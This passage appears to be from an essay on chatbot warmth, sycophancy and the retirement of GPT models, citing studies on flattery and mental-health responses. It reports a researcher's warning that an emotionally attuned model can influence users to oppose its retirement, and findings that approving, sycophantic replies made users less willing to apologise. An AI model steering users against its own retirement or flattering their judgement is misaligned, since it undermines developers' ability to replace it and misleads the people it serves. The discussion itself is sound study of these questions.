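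Some critics treat users' attachment to a model as a reason to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in several GPT models, mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence its users to oppose its retirement. This may be true, but it is a poor reason to ignore those users. People also protest when they lose something that really helped them, and treating every protest as a symptom of attachment would dismiss their objections too.

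Warmth can also be separated from flattery, at least in a short exchange. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how much participants felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. Both depended instead on whether the reply approved of what they had done. A developer could therefore offer a friendly chatbot that still tells users when they are wrong, though the experiment does not rule out that months of warmth make people more dependent.

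Later models did better with vulnerable users. OpenAI had mental health clinicians compare GPT-4o's answers in difficult conversations with those of the October 2025 version of GPT-5. They found that GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable answers about severe mental illness, 42 percent fewer about emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed in only 71 to 77 percent of cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement was large in all three areas.

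In an outside comparison that month, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had meaningfully improved its models in this area, and that the latest ones remained more than 95 percent reliable in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

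Users have a weaker claim to choose a chatbot's manner when the chatbot affects the judgement they need to make that choice. Someone who picks a flattering chatbot for fun knows what they are getting, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought they were getting a fair opinion. Other people can be harmed too. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants read a chatbot reply and then wrote a message to the other person. When the reply disapproved of what they had done, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent when it approved.
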